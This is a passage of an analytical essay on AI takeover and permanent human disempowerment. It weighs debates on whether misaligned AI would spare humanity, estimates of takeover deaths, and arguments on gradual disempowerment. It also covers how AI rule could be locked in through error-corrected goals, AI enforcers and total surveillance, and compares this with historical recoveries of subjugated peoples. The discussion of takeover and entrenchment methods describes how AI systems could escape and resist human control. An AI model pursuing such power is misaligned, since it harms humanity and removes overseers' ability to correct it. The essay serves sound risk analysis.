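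Yudkowsky replies that an AI would still need a motive to do even a small favour. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Yudkowsky accepts that keeping people alive could take even less energy than leaving a gap for sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people would need 800 gigawatts, only a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He thinks the small amount of energy is almost irrelevant if the AI does not want to use it to keep people alive.

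In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would keep people healthy and free only if it valued them for their own sake. An AI whose goal was to discover truths, for example, could find more efficient ways to do so than keeping eight billion people in that condition.

Christiano agrees that the AI would need a motive to keep people alive but thinks a very weak one would be enough. In the discussion of Soares's essay, he guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive or for killing them would outweigh this gain.

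In the 2024 collection, he gives his reasons for expecting AI systems to show some kindness, by which he means a willingness to spend resources on helping weak, existing beings get what they want. He believes humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources this way. Humans are the only intelligent species we can observe, so he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will spend less than a trillionth, which would make them a million times less kind. AI systems also learn from human writing, and training rewards them for at least appearing kind. Humans evolved kindness without anyone designing them to be kind, so a failure to align AI would not rule it out.

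Soares answers that there are many ways to care about people, and most of them would not give people a good future. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most cautious survived. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or treat all animals as nearly equal and build a paradise for nematodes because there are so many of them. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and their best guess is that AI would not care about people even this much.

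Christiano thinks this makes helping sound harder than it is. If people tried to help weaker creatures and the creatures hated the result, most people would try something else. They would also realise that they should not kill the creatures, even without a complete theory of what was good for them. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them to suit its preferences instead of killing them, but he still doubted that it would treat them well.

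Oliver Habryka, who also took part, expects an AI's idea of kindness to change as the AI becomes more powerful and reflects on its values. It might decide that it had no special reason to care about the people who happened to exist, and prefer to create beings it considered better. Christiano does not think humans would lose 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had long enough to reflect, though neither he nor Habryka can test his view on a superintelligence.

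Christiano's case is a good reason not to be certain of extinction. It is much weaker evidence that people would live well, since it rests only on humans, who have been kind to some animals and terrible to others. Soares's objections have less to do with survival than they appear to, because many of his examples describe disempowerment. People whom an AI has edited, caged or ruined by granting their wishes are still alive, at least for a time.

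A commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom* thought most forms of disempowerment were unstable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way eventually end up dead. The survey's author replied that humans tolerate many species that are small obstacles to them. The commenter's argument is stronger the more of a nuisance people are, so it is weakest if the AI is so advanced that keeping them alive uses a negligible share of its resources.

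How much the AI cared about people could also determine how they survived. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Keeping them only as software might take about a trillionth. Protecting the Earth's environment would take the most of the three, but probably still less than a billionth. An AI that cared very little about people might therefore boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter or on a computer, while one that cared slightly more might leave them the planet.

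### How many people might die in a takeover

People would also have to survive the takeover itself. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people then alive on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls his notes on these estimates low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he explains his reasoning.

Industrial growth is the largest source of extinction risk in his estimate. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough. A slight motive might not be enough if the systems were too impatient to accept a short delay, or were racing one another and could not agree to slow down. After allowing for the chance of a stronger motive, he puts the risk of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He adds about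 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent, and about 5% for killings that help the systems gain or keep power, which brings the total to about 25%. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people to die. Across both outcomes, the average share of people who die is about 51%.

In the discussion of Soares's essay, Christiano also gave about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. His main worry was a war between AI systems. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to a civilisation that controls the galaxy, but it could decide which of two rivals wins. Each AI acting separately might then lose a lot by sparing humanity, even though they would lose little by doing so if they all cooperated.

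In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt on *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or have to eliminate them as a threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids can limit the damage from an attack for a while, but deaths may rise suddenly once they fail. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes involve forces that would kill only half the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate what it would lose by sparing people, since current systems often seem irrational when they defy their users.

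Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny number alive in zoo-like conditions. These figures appear to include futures in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

Levin's argument about resistance is persuasive if people could still hurt the AI, but less so if it could disarm everyone before they knew what was happening, which Levin considers unlikely. If he is right, the survivors of a takeover would usually be too few to form anything like the comfortable society of ten billion. But neither estimate covers every route to disempowerment. Greenblatt excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by trading with people and mostly keep their agreements, and gradual disempowerment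 might happen this way without killing anyone.

### The same loss of influence in very different lives

Every outcome in this range could be permanent, and in each one humans could lose practically all influence over civilisation as a whole. People who still governed the Earth would control a planet that receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and would have no more say over other galaxies than people confined to a cell or stored on a disk. If the AI systems did the same things with the rest of the cosmic endowment in each case, a definition of existential catastrophe based on humanity's potential or on expected value would usually classify all these outcomes the same way.

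Their inhabitants might have little else in common. Some might raise families, travel and live to a great age, while others might work under guard or be kept in storage and never revived. About 80% of the 21 people who answered the relevant question in *Quick polls on AGI doom* did not count disempowerment as doom, but the sample was tiny and self-selected, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion. One participant counted even the future with light-touch control and rapidly rising welfare as doom, because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future.

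## What could make AI control permanent, and what could end it

Each of these ways of living could last forever or end within a generation. If an AI regime has the same chance of collapsing every year, that chance must be below about one in 1,400 for the regime to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, and below about one in 1.4 billion for a billion years. Human governments have mostly been far more fragile than that, because rulers die, heirs turn out differently, soldiers change sides and neighbours invade. AI rulers might be able to remove nearly all of these causes of collapse.

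### Why past tyrannies did not last

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or only by luck. Extracts he posted on Econlib (2005) cover the main cases. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

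Caplan concludes that how long such a regime lasts depends mainly on succession. A regime would like to raise successors who have never met a foreign idea, but while freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall dangerously behind. The technologies he fears most are therefore those that would solve the succession problem, and the political change he fears most is a move towards world government, which would remove the rival countries. In a later Econlib post (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork.

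AI control of the whole world would combine both of Caplan's dangers. An AI that does not age would need no heir, and there would be no rivals left for anyone to learn from. A commenter on Econlib added that dynasties tend to decline because the founder's children are usually less formidable, and suggested that cloning might get around this. A dictator's clone would not be an exact copy of the dictator, but an AI could copy itself exactly.

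When Stalin and Mao died, however, the people they had ruled did not gain power. New leaders changed how people were treated, but the Soviet Communist Party governed for another 38 years before it fell, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs. AI rule could follow the same pattern, with one set of AI rulers replacing another and people regaining no power.

### Goals that do not wear out

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that it is technically feasible for an AI regime to last almost indefinitely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. With AGI, they argue, it would be possible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of goals without losing information, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.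 They do not predict that anybody will build such an institution, and they assume that it would start with enough economic and military power to defend itself.

Preserving the goals takes only ordinary engineering. Stored data degrades when bits flip, but a system with several copies can compare them and restore each bit to the value most copies hold. Suppose the goals take up a billion bits, the system compares its copies once a year, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between comparisons. With three copies, the majority would be wrong roughly three billion times over a trillion years. With nine copies, the chance of one or more such errors over the same period is about one in eight million.

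This calculation works only if the copies fail independently. A flaw in the software that compares them could corrupt all nine at once, as could an enemy who reached every site, and both threats are harder to guard against than random decay.

Even a perfectly preserved text needs interpretation, and courts disagree about what a constitution requires in situations its drafters never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could deal with this by preserving minds as well as documents. A regime could store the original AI, or a detailed computer emulation of a human founder's brain, and consult it whenever the meaning of a goal was in doubt. If a later system had drifted away from the goals, the stored mind could correct or replace it. Keeping a founder available for ever could also stop successors from repudiating him after his death, as Stalin's colleagues did in 1956.

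Human rulers also depend on enforcers who can refuse an order. An AI ruler could run its police and armies with copies of itself, or with other systems it had tested in millions of simulated emergencies. Surveillance used to depend on people too, who had to read letters, listen to calls and monitor one another. AI systems could check every message and camera feed without human informers, and could detect a conspiracy while it still involved only two people.

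Early control of space would remove the last places where a rival might start. A regime that reached other stars first could stop anyone else from leaving Earth, and could spread its goals and defences across thousands of systems so that no single local disaster would end it. But distance makes central control harder. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so an outpost on one side would wait at least 200,000 years for an answer from the other. Each outpost would have to correct its own errors and restrain its own ambitions, because the centre might not learn of a failure for tens of thousands of years.

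Most of these tools would work just as well for people. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill predicts that the variance in the future's value, roughly how much is still undecided about how well things will go, will shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. His summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and lasting self-modification. He is not very confident that these will happen. But if he is right about their effects, a human dictator with obedient AGI could be as hard to remove as an AI, so the technical case for lock-in gives no special reason to expect an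 AI to be in charge.

### Losing control without a ruler

A regime of this kind lasts because a ruler wants it to. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such ruler, so the argument that people could never recover their influence has to be about incentives. *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, calls the loss "effectively irreversible".

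"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of people's deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems depend on people. People can easily underestimate how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Once AI removes the need for human labor, people's deliberate choices lose force too. A strike achieves nothing against an employer with no human employees, and a boycott by people with little money costs a company little. AI systems also act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people did, so a business that profits from compulsive use of its product will get better at causing it.

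The losses then reinforce one another. Companies that have replaced their workers can spend part of their profits lobbying for laws that let them replace more. They can also pay for media that make the change look natural, so fewer voters object.

The process would be hard to reverse because every remedy depends on another system that people are also losing control of. The state could protect people's incomes, but only if it still answered to voters, and voters might no longer want to insist on that after years of reading and watching what AI systems had produced.

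Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the argument but thinks the remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose would fail. One is to require human approval for important decisions, but he expects the approvers to understand little of what they approve and to know that they will be replaced if they slow things down. Another is to restrict what AI systems may own, but an AI could pay a human to hold assets on its behalf. He also distinguishes the point when people die from an earlier point after which they can't realistically regain control. He quotes the researcher Davidad, who thought in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. If the two are that far apart, AI control could become permanent while daily life still looked normal.

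Evidence from late 2026 on the first step, the fall in the need for human work, is mixed. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Yet US unemployment was 4.0% that month, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026).

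So AI's ability to replace people has grown much faster than actual replacement. Employers and governments still need human work, which by Kulveit and colleagues' own account gives people leverage they could use now. The unemployment figure is less reassuring about the future. We can infer little from it about who makes decisions inside firms, and an AI that fails most freelance projects may displace few workers even if one that fails few projects could displace many.

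The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the argument's starting point. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment* (2025), he calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but asks when humans were ever in control. Nobody has ever steered the world economy, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that the economy has had to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. Being needed can matter even without control, as it did for horses in 1900.

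Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In their account, society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements, people who resist when they feel pressured, and countries that take different paths. Some of these reactions may start before the technology arrives, because people expect it. Jedlička therefore thinks the trend could branch, stall or reverse.

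Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence smoothly, and it lowers the probability that they lose it at all. It is a weaker reason to expect them to regain it late in the process, since protest works largely by withholding something the other side needs. Opposition also has to succeed in every major country, or firms and governments in the others will gain the advantage.

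### Whether the owners would lose power too

The most developed criticism is that AI systems loyal to their owners would make some people extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would keep its influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that wages would disappear, but people would still own capital and could have AI systems invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would not necessarily accumulate wealth. Anyone can make more of them by adding computers, so competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything they earned above that. The people who owned capital would also decide which culture sold, because they would be the ones buying it.

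According to the essay, it is especially hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power. If their AI systems were truthful, the systems would warn them, and since there are only dozens of these leaders, they could probably agree to stop. The essay allows that everybody could be disempowered even if engineers had solved alignment, but its guess is that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

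Kulveit replied in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real power. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the king's name. Medieval kings had a lot of say over those taxes and could spend the money, but the present king has practically no say. Kulveit also thinks it is a mistake to picture a few dozen people controlling a state or a large corporation, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. Government AI systems would probably be loyal to the institution, and officials would then end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems were instead loyal to a president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

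Another commenter pointed out that English kings first lost power by force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and after the French executed Louis XVI, British monarchs had good reason to give up the rest peacefully. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere. This is a fair account of the history, but Kulveit's point still holds, because the British case shows that a title and an income can outlast the power that once came with them.

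On wealth, the replies were that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people who cannot work depend on it completely. A pensioner who loses their pension might starve, because they have no wages to live on. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could miss much of the growth even with excellent financial advice. Critics answered that these investment rules would hold back most AI systems at least as much. This seems right, and suggests that the rules would widen the wealth gap between rich and poor people more than the gap between people and AI systems.

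The exchange about culture went better for Kulveit. He argued that culture largely creates consumers' preferences. As an example, he said that anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than their owners. The critic answered that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But owners who tell their systems to maximise attention or profit may not care what the audience comes to believe, and they are part of the audience themselves.

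Mowshowitz makes a related point against Cowen, who assumes that whoever owns an AI controls it. He argues that owners will let their systems act alone because human oversight puts a firm at a disadvantage. The critic objects that a person can leave an AI to make money unsupervised and still own the money. Whether the owner keeps power then depends on whether the AI, or anyone else, will still do what the owner asks.

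Another reply is that the owners might willingly give up control. A co-author imagined people accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a century, after which their AI takes over their domain and does as it pleases. Each person who accepts gains an immediate advantage, which pressures the others to do the same. In this scenario, AIs gain control without anyone being deceived or any AI breaking its word.

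After setting out these objections, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct the best version of the argument and finds it more convincing than expected. The scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and AI systems that do not seek power but do not fully share human goals. To compete, people have to use systems that pass on less than 1% of the value to them and spend the rest on the systems' own goals. Hardly anyone dies, so elites have little selfish reason to stop this, and they adopt beliefs that imply nothing has been lost. Rival countries cannot agree to slow down because none will let another's AI inspect its own.

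The author still thought such a large cultural change unlikely, partly because cultures often change when older generations die, and people with access to advanced medicine might not die. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence long before they die. Longer lives could slow the change while most people still opposed it, but could also make it harder to undo once most people approved.

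The criticism succeeds against the claim that all humans would lose influence by default even if AI systems were loyal. It is easier to see how most people would lose their influence than how the last few thousand would. But concentration of power could also be a step toward the disempowerment of everyone, because a handful of owners would be easier to replace, deceive or buy off than eight billion voters and workers.

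### Which endings survive technological maturity

AI control could end if the AI systems' goals drift, or if the systems fight one another, are destroyed by something external, or decide to give control back. The likelihood of each depends on whether the AI civilisation has reached technological maturity, the point at which it has almost nothing important left to invent.

Goal drift is a serious threat to a young regime. To stay ahead of its rivals, an AI has to build more capable successors that share its goals. People would have failed to solve this same alignment problem in any world where misaligned AI had taken over. The AI would be in a better position than its makers because it could copy itself instead of training something new, and if it had no rivals, it could delay an upgrade until it was sure the successor would share its goals. Once the regime matures, the upgrades stop, and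 error correction only has to preserve the existing systems. Drift would remain most likely in isolated outposts.

If an AI's goals drifted at random, they would also be unlikely to drift towards restoring human government. The exception is AI that is already fairly well aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that moderate misalignment might be unstable, because society could have millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, work on alignment for years. If they were aligned well enough to make honest progress, each generation would improve the alignment of the next, and people could recover effective control. Otherwise, their misalignment would persist or grow into a desire for power. This could work only while people can still assign the researchers the task.

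Conflict between AI systems could bring down a regime at almost any stage, particularly if the systems are so far apart that detecting an attack or verifying a promise takes a long time. But technologically mature rivals would have the same technology, so none could win by inventing a new weapon, and they would gain more by dividing resources than by destroying them in a war. People would benefit from a war only if one side needed their help or if all sides destroyed one another. The first is plausible early on, when humans still hold land, factories and legal authority, but later they would have little to offer an AI looking for allies.

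Even frequent wars might therefore do little to restore human control. Suppose that an AI regime fell once every million years on average, and that one new regime in a thousand restored human control. People would wait a billion years on average to regain control, which could be most of the time that the Earth remains habitable.

Outside shocks would also become less likely to end AI control over time. Early AI systems would depend on a few chip factories and a lot of electricity, while people can survive with farms and hand tools. A solar storm or a war that wrecked the factories might therefore end AI control and leave many people alive. Once the systems had spread across thousands of stars, no natural disaster could reach them all until the universe ran out of usable energy, and any disaster that came close to doing so would probably kill the people on Earth first. Finnveden, Riedel and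 Shulman acknowledge that an outside force could stop even a well-designed institution. A sufficiently advanced alien civilisation might be such a force, but it would have no obvious reason to put humans back in charge.

Maturity makes all of these endings less likely except a decision to return control. The institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe pursue their goals until something stops them or until the goals imply that they should stop. If an AI's goals included handing power back after a thousand years, or once people had met some condition, error correction would protect that instruction just as it would protect any other.

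An AI would choose to return control to humans only if its goals favoured doing so from the start. An AI that seized power because it wanted the resources for itself would gain nothing by giving them up, and the better it preserved its goals, the less likely it would be to change its mind. A return is more plausible if its makers partly succeeded in aligning it, or if it was unsure of its own values and wanted to leave the question open. Even then, it might return only the Earth, which would be a tiny fraction of a galactic civilisation's resources.

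Gradual disempowerment is different because the AI systems involved may never have aimed to gain power. If they still followed instructions, people could in principle regain control by agreeing to tell the systems to hand it back. But competition would discourage them, because whoever took back decisions first would fall behind. This pressure would ease if the competitors merged or made a binding agreement, which a mature civilisation might well do. The agreement would still have to give people a say, and AI systems or a few remaining owners might draft it without them.

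Nearly all the remaining routes out of AI control are therefore most likely to work early on, and the longer that control lasts, the more reason there is to expect it to continue. Suppose people initially think it equally likely that their rulers have a 1% chance of falling each year or no chance at all. If the rulers are still in place after 500 years, the probability that they ever had that 1% yearly chance has dropped from 50% to less than 1%.

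## Whether subjugated peoples' recoveries show that humanity could recover

By 371 BC, Sparta had ruled the Messenians, a neighbouring Greek people, for about 350 years. Suppose an observer had at first thought it equally likely that Spartan rule had a 1% chance of ending each year and that it had no chance of ending. By 371 BC, the observer would have been about 97% sure that it would never end. Within two years the Messenians were free. Many other conquered or enslaved peoples have regained their freedom, some of them after centuries. The argument from history is that nobody should therefore presume any subjugation permanent, whether the rulers are people or AI systems.

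The observer was wrong to consider only two possibilities. Rulers with a 0.2% chance of falling each year have about even odds of lasting 350 years, so a long reign does not rule out an eventual fall. Whether this should comfort anyone under AI rule depends on why past peoples recovered and whether the same causes could operate again.

### Peoples who recovered and peoples who did not

The Spartans made the Messenians into helots, unfree farmers who handed over part of every harvest. Helots greatly outnumbered Spartan citizens, and they revolted in large numbers after an earthquake in 464 BC, but Sparta kept Messenia. The Messenians gained their freedom after Thebes, another Greek power, defeated the Spartan army at Leuctra in 371 BC. The Theban general Epaminondas then invaded Spartan territory, freed the Messenians and founded a city for them. The helots of Laconia, Sparta's home region,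 had to wait much longer, and about 6,000 of them were still buying their freedom in 223 BC.

Enslaved people made up nearly nine in ten inhabitants of the French colony of Saint-Domingue. They rose up in 1791, while revolution was dividing France. Two years later, with Britain and Spain attacking the colony, French commissioners declared emancipation, partly to recruit the rebels as soldiers. Napoleon later sent an army to restore French control. Yellow fever killed much of it, a new war with Britain cut off reinforcements, and an army made up largely of formerly enslaved people defeated the rest. Haiti declared independence in 1804.

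The rulers of the British Empire voted to end slavery in 1833. Decades of campaigning had turned much of the British public against it, and a revolt by tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans in 1831 had made it look dangerous as well as wrong. Parliament's abolition act paid £20 million to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved. About 800,000 people became fully free by 1838, but they did not gain control of the places where they lived. Jamaica, for example, remained a colony until 1962. In Bales's terms, abolition greatly reduced domination and incapacitation but reduced disenfranchisement much less.

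Most colonies regained self-government in the decades after the Second World War. The war had weakened the European empires, nationalist movements made colonies expensive to hold, and both superpowers opposed colonial rule. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960 alone.

East Timor was a late case of recovery, and its prospects once looked very poor. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) describes how Indonesia invaded in 1975 and by 1980 had destroyed the armed resistance and killed nearly a third of the population. The survivors turned increasingly to protest, including inside Indonesia. In 1991 a British filmmaker recorded Indonesian troops killing more than 200 people at a funeral procession, and the following year the US Congress cut off funds for training Indonesian officers. After Indonesia's dictator fell in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum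 in which almost 80% of voters chose independence. East Timor became a state in 2002.

Other peoples never recovered. Taíno chiefdoms governed Hispaniola when Columbus arrived in 1492. Forced labour, violence and European diseases destroyed them so quickly that by the mid-sixteenth century Spanish observers counted only a few hundred Taíno there. A Taíno leader called Enriquillo held out in the mountains for over a decade and won a treaty in 1533, but too few people were left to rebuild what the Spanish had destroyed. Many Caribbean people have Taíno ancestry, and some identify as Taíno today, but the chiefdoms never returned. The Old Prussians, a Baltic people, lost a fourteen-year uprising against the Teutonic Knights in 1274. German settlers moved in and their state took the Prussian name, and the last speakers of the Old Prussian language died in the early eighteenth century.

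These losses happened either because a people became too few to recover or because their descendants stopped thinking of themselves as a people with something to regain. Both could also happen under AI rule. Nobody knows what share of conquered peoples ended this way, because many left no records. A list of famous liberations therefore makes recovery look more common than it was.

### How often resistance succeeds

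Better data exist for the twentieth century. Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

Success depended heavily on what the rulers' own forces did. Large-scale defections, in which soldiers or police stopped following orders, occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. That figure is a ratio of odds, so a campaign with a 20% chance of succeeding without defections would have about a 92% chance with them. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, and the analysis doesn't account for the order of events, so some soldiers may have changed sides because the campaign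 was already winning.

Secession was much harder. According to *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, only four of 41 violent secession campaigns succeeded, and no nonviolent ones did. People who wanted to govern the Earth and leave the rest of the galaxy to AI systems would in effect be trying to secede, although the Earth would be a much smaller loss to a galactic civilisation than a province is to a state.

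Resistance has become less successful since then. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the data to 2019 and found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. The average peak turnout of nonviolent campaigns had fallen to 1.3% of the population, from 2.7% in the 1990s. Governments had also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, though Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. For 1990 to 2020, *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul 2026) counts 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns, or 46%.

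Other researchers dispute the comparison with violence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) report that the 2011 book misstated some results and that its main finding does not hold under reasonable changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan responded in August 2026 with a working paper, listed among Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, and in its title they call the evidence "surprisingly strong". The argument from history does not depend on who is right, since it relies only on the fact that many campaigns succeeded, whether violent or nonviolent.

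A more serious problem for the argument is that, as Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge, their data probably favour success, because a movement that the authorities crush at the start may leave no trace. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) examines the same worry, that scholars study the campaigns that are easiest to see. The Spartans crushed at least one possible movement before it began. According to Thucydides, they once invited the helots to name their bravest men for release, chose about 2,000 and secretly killed them, reasoning that the boldest would be the most likely to rebel. AI surveillance might find such people without a trick. So the success rate among campaigns that got started, even if accurate, would overstate the chances of a population whose rulers could stop nearly all campaigns from starting.

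### Numbers, labour and technology

The cases suggest that six things can help a subjugated people recover: their numbers, the rulers' need for their labour, outside allies, divisions among the rulers, a change in the rulers' moral views, and the ability to learn the rulers' technology. Often these worked only in combination. The helots outnumbered the Spartans, who depended on their labour, for three and a half centuries, but most of Messenia stayed under Spartan control until an outside ally arrived.

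Outnumbering their rulers helps subjugated people partly because a ruler with few soldiers cannot be everywhere at once. AI systems could copy themselves and build machines, so people might not outnumber them for long. A large crowd can also make soldiers hesitate to enforce orders, because they may recognise neighbours in it or decide that the government is about to lose. An AI enforcer might not hesitate, and if it did, the cause would be its values more than the size of the crowd.

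Withholding labour would give humans no leverage if AI systems could do all the work themselves. The Spanish forced the Taíno to mine gold and brought in enslaved Africans as the Taíno died, so the colony survived the loss of an entire workforce. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

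A people's usefulness to their rulers can also prolong their subjugation. Sparta held on to Messenia because Spartan citizens lived off helot farming, and Napoleon wanted Saint-Domingue for its plantations. Rulers who gain nothing from their subjects have less reason to hold them, and some European governments gave up colonies that cost more than they were worth. AI systems above Bales's Goldilocks zone might let people go for the same reason, but that would not restore people's influence over civilisation.

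Subjugated peoples often learned their rulers' methods. Helots fought as heavy infantry in Spartan armies, and Haitian generals commanded French troops before they fought against them. East Timorese activists studied at Indonesian universities, learned the language and used Indonesia's courts and constitution. These peoples could do this because they could learn anything their rulers could. A chimpanzee could not learn to design a rifle, and people might likewise never understand a superintelligence's designs, however long they studied.

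However, people can use technology they don't understand, so people under AI rule might get hold of AI systems that still obeyed them and use these to resist. This is the most plausible way technology could help them recover, though a ban on rival AI would block it. The resistance would depend on AI systems whose loyalty its members could not check, so in practice it would be an alliance with those systems.

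### Allies, divisions and moral change

Thebes could free the Messenians because it was independent of Sparta. If a regime controlled the whole planet, the people under it would have no independent neighbour to help them. Unless aliens intervened, any ally would have to come from among the AI systems, so help from outside allies would be almost the same route to recovery as divisions among the rulers.

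Foreign help was not always decisive. Stephan and Chenoweth found that open support from a foreign state nearly tripled violent campaigns' chances of success but had no detectable effect on nonviolent ones. They suggest that activists may come to rely on foreign help and neglect their supporters at home.

Divisions among AI systems look more promising. Different developers build them, their goals may conflict, and a war between them could create openings that no human movement could. In the historical cases, though, the rival powers usually had a use for the people they freed. The French commissioners needed soldiers, and an independent Messenia weakened Sparta by depriving it of farmland and workers. Sparta itself promised freedom to helots who would fight on its side when the Thebans invaded, and more than 6,000 volunteered. Mature AI rivals would have no such use for people. The chance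 to benefit from divisions therefore depends partly on people's numbers and labour, the sources of power that AI would weaken most.

Rivals may also cooperate against their subjects. Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* notes that authoritarian governments often help one another repress democracy activists. Similarly, AI systems that disagreed about everything else might agree that people should not regain the ability to build a competitor.

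Defection could work differently if a regime's enforcers were AI systems. Human armies usually break up one unit at a time, as soldiers watch what others do. Copies of a single AI system would tend to make the same decision when given the same information. Crowds or appeals would then be unlikely to win over only a few units, but an argument or discovery that persuaded one copy might persuade them all. A regime could guard against this by using several different systems, but that would bring back the risk of divisions among its enforcers.

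Moral appeal is the only means of recovery that could work even if AI systems were united and people were weak. British abolitionists had no army in the Caribbean, and most British voters had never met an enslaved person. The campaign's best-known image, made in 1787, showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Abolitionists used it to ask people to apply a principle that many already held, that men should not treat their brothers as property, to the enslaved people they had left out.

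The same could be true of an AI whose goals never changed. If those goals already included some concern for minds like ours, the AI might treat people better after learning something about them or noticing an inconsistency in its own conduct. An AI without that concern could understand the abolitionists' arguments perfectly, as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it, but the arguments would give it no reason to change how it treated people.

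Once AI systems were in control, people could argue with them but could do little to make them disagree with one another or to make any of them care. People have some influence over both things beforehand, because developers decide how to train AI systems and governments can affect how many independent ones exist. Deliberately dividing the systems would carry its own danger, since a war among them could kill the people the division was supposed to protect.

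### Whether the rulers' abilities break the analogy

All of these peoples recovered from rule by other humans, who had roughly the same abilities, needed the same food and sleep, and could die of the same wounds. Stephan and Chenoweth note that differences of culture, religion and language between a movement and its opponents could reduce the movement's leverage. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) finds that campaigns made up only of groups excluded from power succeed less often than campaigns made up only of privileged groups. People and AI systems could differ far more than any two human groups do, and under permanent disempowerment all of humanity would be a group excluded from power.

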